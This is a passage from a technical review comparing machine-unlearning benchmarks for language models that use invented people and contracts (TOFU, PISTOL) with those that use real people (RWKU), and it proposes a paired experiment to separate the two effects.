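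A model learns about a real person from text that words the facts in many ways and mixes them with other facts, and the tester doesn't know all the links between them. The tester also has to check what the model knew beforehand. *PULSE* (2025), a test for models that take images as well as text, uses only celebrities about whom the pretrained model already answers well. Testing with real people is harder but more realistic. *PreUnlearn* (2026) describes removing facts from a pretrained model as closer to real deployment than teaching a model facts and then removing them. But Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri point out that companies also fine-tune models on private user data, so real removal requests can concern fine-tuned knowledge too.

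### TOFU and the model that never saw the authors

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) created the invented people that many later studies use. They doubted that anyone could define what it means for a model to forget a former president or a pop star. They expected requests to be forgotten to come mostly from private people who appear in a few documents, and wanted to imitate someone mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. Ada Venn is much more like that person than like Stephen King.

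Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. In a trial run with 50 authors, most were born between 1970 and 1980, especially in 1975, and most of their books had titles about echoes, shadows, tides or whispers. A model could have guessed such facts without learning them, so the researchers fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs in advance, and took words for the book titles from a list of real books.

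Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on ROUGE before it was fine-tuned on facts about the invented authors and 0.98 afterward. The first score is roughly the baseline for a model without that knowledge, and tests that use celebrities have no such baseline. It is probably as high as 0.36 because the reference answers are full sentences that repeat words from the question.

The model must forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. To check whether it has, Maini and colleagues compute a ratio for each question:

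truth ratio = average probability of five false answers / probability of a reworded true answer

Each probability is adjusted for the length of the answer. Suppose the true answer is that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. If the false answers, such as romance, average 0.15, the ratio is 0.25. A model without this knowledge would give a ratio nearer 1. Maini and colleagues collect the ratios from the unlearned model and the comparison model, and use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the two sets could come from the same distribution. The test's p-value is their score for forgetting, so a high value is good.

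None of the four methods reached a p-value of 0.05 when the model had to forget two authors. Some methods reached high p-values on larger forget sets, but the resulting models were unusable.

A p-value also depends on the number of questions. The two-author task has 40 questions and the ten-author task has 200. By the standard formula, the p-value falls below 0.05 when the largest gap between the two cumulative curves reaches about 0.30 with 40 questions, but only about 0.14 with 200. A model with a gap of 0.2 would therefore pass the two-author task and fail the ten-author one. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes TOFU's ten-author task as much harder than the two-author one because its scores are generally under 0.01. Some of that difference may come from the test being more sensitive with more questions.

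TOFU also gave early evidence of how unlearning affects neighbouring knowledge. When Llama-2-7B unlearned ten invented authors by gradient ascent with retained data, its ROUGE score fell sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general facts. Maini and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge is entangled. However, as well as sharing a subject, the invented authors were all learned in the same fine-tuning run and the same format, so the order of the damage might reflect how the model learned the facts rather than what they were about.

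TOFU cannot show much about links between people, because it has almost none. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*, looked for links and found mainly shared countries of birth. They compared unlearning American authors, who share a country with others in the dataset, with unlearning authors who were the only ones from their country. The difference was 2 to 5 points on a scale where the methods scored between about 20 and 75. When they replaced half of an author's questions with questions about invented friends, teachers and co-authors, the difference was still at most 6 points.

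### A network of invented contracts

Qiu and colleagues then built PISTOL, a procedure for generating invented data in which entities are linked in a chosen network. The entities are companies and people with random names, such as Empblq LLC and Jkeq Cyfz, and the links are contracts between them. Each contract has 20 randomly generated details, each with a short-answer question. No language model supplies the facts, so the data cannot contain the model-generated patterns that spoiled the trial version of TOFU.

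In the first network, company A has eight contracts, company B has seven and company C has one. The model must forget either the contract between A and B or the one between A and C. A second data set has three groups of ten companies, joined by 9, 21 or 45 contracts. The deviation score measures how far the result is from ideal:

deviation = 100 × √(F² + (1 − K)²)

F is the ROUGE score on the contract to forget and K is the score on the contracts to keep, so a perfect result scores zero. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

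| Method | Contract A–B | Contract A–C | Network of 45 contracts | Network of 9 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 54.4 | 33.1 | 57.6 | 43.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retained data | 65.6 | 29.4 | 62.3 | 53.8 |
| DPO | 31.6 | 25.1 | 23.0 | 22.1 |
| NPO | 39.8 | 37.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 |

The better-connected contract was harder to remove in 14 of 15 combinations of model and method. Qiu and colleagues report this for all 15, but with a KL penalty on Mistral the scores were 66.8 and 74.0, which is the opposite result. Connections mattered much less for DPO and NPO than for gradient ascent. The last two NPO figures are somewhat suspect, because the scores and error margins behind them are identical to three decimal places.

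*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) repeated the comparison with answers expanded into full sentences and again found that the contract between A and B was harder to unlearn.

PISTOL's result concerns interference between facts that share a name. The details of each contract are random, so nobody can deduce the delivery terms between A and B from A's other contracts. PISTOL therefore doesn't test whether a forgotten fact can still be deduced from others, which the invented family tests directly. Its result suggests that facts about a well-connected employer would be harder to remove cleanly than facts about an isolated one.

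Qiu and colleagues also claim that the effect holds for pretraining data, but their evidence is weaker. They replaced an invented name and address in the densest network with the name Goldman Sachs or William Shakespeare. The contracts were still invented and the model still learned them in fine-tuning, so only the name was familiar. Goldman Sachs, the name with more web search results, was harder to forget in 12 of 15 comparisons, although the paper suggests it was harder in all of them.

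Their tables include a more useful comparison. In 23 of 30 cases, an invented contract was harder to remove when it contained one of the real names instead of invented ones. If that holds generally, Ada Venn is easier to forget with an invented employer, the Norrholm Institute, than with a famous one. The difference could simply come from how a model splits up names, since it breaks "Jkeq" into unusual fragments and may store a fact about it differently from a fact about Shakespeare.

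### Knowledge added late and knowledge learned early

The results of Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri show that fine-tuned knowledge can be shallow. After Llama-2-7B had learned each fact about the invented family in a single wording, it gave the right completion an average probability of 0.95 in that wording and 0.47 in a new one. Training on three wordings raised the probability in a new wording to 0.68. For TOFU's invented authors, the probability dropped from 0.99 to 0.12, although a low figure is less surprising there because the model must reproduce a whole sentence that could be phrased in many ways.

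Any test that keeps only questions the model could answer before unlearning will probably discard many of the chained and reversed ones, because a model that knows a fact in only one wording tends to fail them. The remaining questions may be too few or too easy to show a leak.

TOFU's requests are also easier to carry out. When the models had learned from mixed paragraphs, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri's score for selective forgetting stayed between 0.58 and 0.60 on the TOFU authors. On the invented family it was about 0.5, which means no selectivity. A TOFU request covers everything about an author, so the model should forget or keep each paragraph as a whole, whereas Ada Venn wants the model to forget only one fact in a paragraph about her career.

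The researchers did not test whether these findings hold for knowledge learned in pretraining. A proper test would require pretraining a model on a large, controlled body of text, which they could not afford, and the makers of most existing models don't disclose their training data. They did fine-tune on the family facts with the same objective that pretraining uses, which gives some indirect support that the findings would hold.

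Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared real and invented entities directly, in models that take images as well as text. They paired real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with invented ones, and taught the models the invented half by fine-tuning. Then they ran the unlearning method NPO with identical settings on both halves. In both models they tested, accuracy on the invented entities dropped sharply within the first pass over the data, while accuracy on the real ones, which the models had learned in pretraining, fell much more slowly. The gap was smaller when they averaged over eight unlearning methods, because some removed almost nothing and others badly damaged the model.

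They also give a mathematical argument. If a model learned the target only in fine-tuning, putting the weights back to their earlier values removes it at no cost to what the model knew before. For pretrained knowledge there are no earlier values to go back to, and under their assumptions the loss on other knowledge is at least

μγ² / 2K² − ε₀γ / K

Here γ is how far the score on the target must fall, and K is the most that score can change per unit of weight movement. The weights must therefore move by at least γ/K. The constant μ sets how quickly other knowledge degrades as the weights move, and ε₀ limits how much that knowledge could improve at first. Chew and colleagues require ε₀ to be small enough for the loss to be positive.

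The argument depends mostly on the assumption about μ, which is that moving the weights in any direction eventually harms other knowledge. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. The argument about fine-tuning also doesn't fit TOFU, because restoring the old weights would remove all 200 authors and the model has to keep at least 180 of them. It describes a company that wants to undo a whole fine-tuning run, which the company could do by restoring a saved copy of the model, without an unlearning method.

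Other comparisons are harder to interpret. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) uses PISTOL's contracts for fine-tuned knowledge and 217 questions about real authors and world facts for pretrained knowledge, so the two sets differ in the kind of question as well as the kind of knowledge. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) reports that its method works on both real entities and 20 TOFU authors added by fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that the two are equally hard to unlearn.

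### How often the model has met the fact

Real people also differ in how often they appear in training data. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested whether facts that appear more often are harder to unlearn. They trained four small models, with 20 million to 210 million weights, from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. One group of people appeared ten times as often as the rest, in varied wordings. The researchers then used only questions and answers to make the models unlearn facts, and tested the models both on questions and on completing biographies.

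In the smallest model, gradient ascent pushed accuracy on questions about a person's employer well below 20 per cent for both frequent and rare people. A tester who used only these questions would have seen no difference between the two groups, but the model could still complete the biographies of frequent people about 20 percentage points more often than those of rare people. Larger models lost more of the answers and kept more of the biographies, so the gap between the two tests widened.

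The same researchers then tested real facts in OLMo-7B, an open model whose training text is public. They counted how often a country and its capital, or a book and its author, appeared close together in that text, and compared the most frequent third of facts with the least frequent third. The frequent facts were at least 100 times as common and were harder to remove. Even when the model stopped producing a frequent answer, its score on judging the answer true or false stayed above 99 per cent.

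Frequency therefore has a similar effect on invented and real facts. This seems to conflict with Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri's finding that more wordings made forgetting easier. But they gave every fact the extra wordings, whereas Krishnan and colleagues gave the model more exposure to some people than to others. Forgetting may depend on how well the model knows the target compared with the facts around it. If so, facts about celebrities would be harder to forget than facts about Ada Venn.

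### One procedure applied to both

Shah and colleagues ran their full procedure, from the model's own graph to the chained questions, on the celebrities in RWKU and on the TOFU authors. These are their averages over twelve unlearning methods on the same Llama model, followed by the rank correlation with each older benchmark:

| Measure | Real people | Invented authors |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions still answered | 20.1% | 20.6% |
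| Three-hop questions still answered | 33.9% | 33.7% |
| Facts one link away kept | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| Facts two links away kept | 67.7% | 66.9% |
| Agreement with the older test on forgetting | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Agreement with the older test on retention | 0.75 | 0.58 |

The exact tie at one link is presumably a coincidence, but the other upper rows are nearly as close. Leakage rises with the length of the chain for both groups, and facts nearest to the target are damaged most. Results for individual methods differ a little more between the groups. The prompt-only method left 93.4 per cent of the relation questions intact for real people and 87.2 per cent for invented ones. The researchers estimate that training on retained data or adding a KL penalty raised average retention by about 18 to 20 per cent for real people and 10 to 15 per cent for invented ones.

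These results don't necessarily contradict those of Chew and colleagues, who tracked the speed of forgetting under identical settings. Shah and colleagues measured the final result of each method, and a slow decline can reach the same level as a fast one. Neither test compares matched text facts. The celebrities and the authors differ in fame, in the number of facts known about them and in when the model learned those facts, and the effects of several of these differences could cancel out.

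### Which findings carry over

Patterns carry over best from invented entities to real ones. With both real and invented people, methods that suppress the direct answer leave indirect ones intact, and the damage is worst near the target. Wu, Yadav and colleagues reached the same conclusion about deep unlearning when they added real facts to their invented family. The ranking of methods carries over less reliably. In the image tests, a method that prunes neurons beat gradient ascent with retained data on an older benchmark of invented people but lost to it on Chew and colleagues' real people and objects. Chew and colleagues also changed the tuning and tested on unseen examples, so the use of invented people may not explain the difference.

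The share of facts a method removes for invented entities doesn't carry over to real ones. A method that removes 95 per cent of the facts about an invented author with few side effects has removed knowledge that the model learned recently, mostly in a few wordings, and that has few links to anything else. The evidence doesn't support expecting 95 per cent for a celebrity. It is safer to generalise from failure, since a method that can't remove isolated, newly added facts is unlikely to do better on entangled ones. But a method can also fail to match TOFU's comparison model because of a small statistical difference that nobody would notice by asking the model questions.

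Invented people may also not stay unknown to models. Qiu and colleagues warn that published benchmarks can leak into the pretraining data of newer models. A tester can check for this by asking the model about the invented people before fine-tuning.

### A paired experiment

Most comparisons change two things at once, the reality of the person and the stage at which the model learned the facts. Separating them takes four groups, and studies have already come close to each:

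| | Learned in pretraining | Added by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Real person | The celebrities in RWKU | The contracts naming Shakespeare |
| Invented person | The biographies of Krishnan and colleagues | The TOFU authors |

Comparing RWKU with TOFU means moving diagonally across this table. A paired experiment would fill all four cells with matched facts in one model. It could start from OLMo, where a tester can count how often each real fact appears in the training text, and proceed as follows:

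1. Choose real people with a target fact, a few supporting facts and some neighbouring facts, and draw the graph for each.
2. Give each person an invented twin with the same graph, the same relations and names of similar length. Ada Venn's twin would also direct a lab that belongs to her employer.
3. Write texts about the twins that copy the real ones in number, wording and mixture with other facts. Add the twins to one copy of the model by ordinary fine-tuning and to another by mixing the texts into continued pretraining.
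4. For the remaining cell, fine-tune on true facts about real people that the model doesn't yet know.
5. Match the groups on direct, reversed and two-hop accuracy before unlearning, and discard pairs that differ.
6. Unlearn until direct accuracy reaches the same level in every group, then compare the other questions and the damage to neighbours.

Chew and colleagues found that one method clearly beat another at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ but lost to it by a wide margin at 5 × 10⁻⁵. The tester should therefore tune each method's settings separately for each group, using people who don't appear in the final test.

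Pairing each real person with an invented twin makes the result easier to interpret. Suppose 200 pairs are tested after unlearning. In 110 pairs, both facts leak or neither does. In 60, only the real person's fact leaks, and in 30, only the twin's. The real facts leak more often by 15 percentage points. If real and invented facts were equally likely to leak, the remaining 90 pairs should split about evenly, and a split of 60 to 30 would be very unlikely by chance.

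There would still be no comparison model for the real people, because making one requires pretraining again without the documents that mention them. A tester could do this with a model of a few hundred million weights. But in the experiments of Krishnan and colleagues, the gap between what a model would answer and what it could still complete grew with model size, so testing a small model would probably make forgetting look more complete than it is in a large one.
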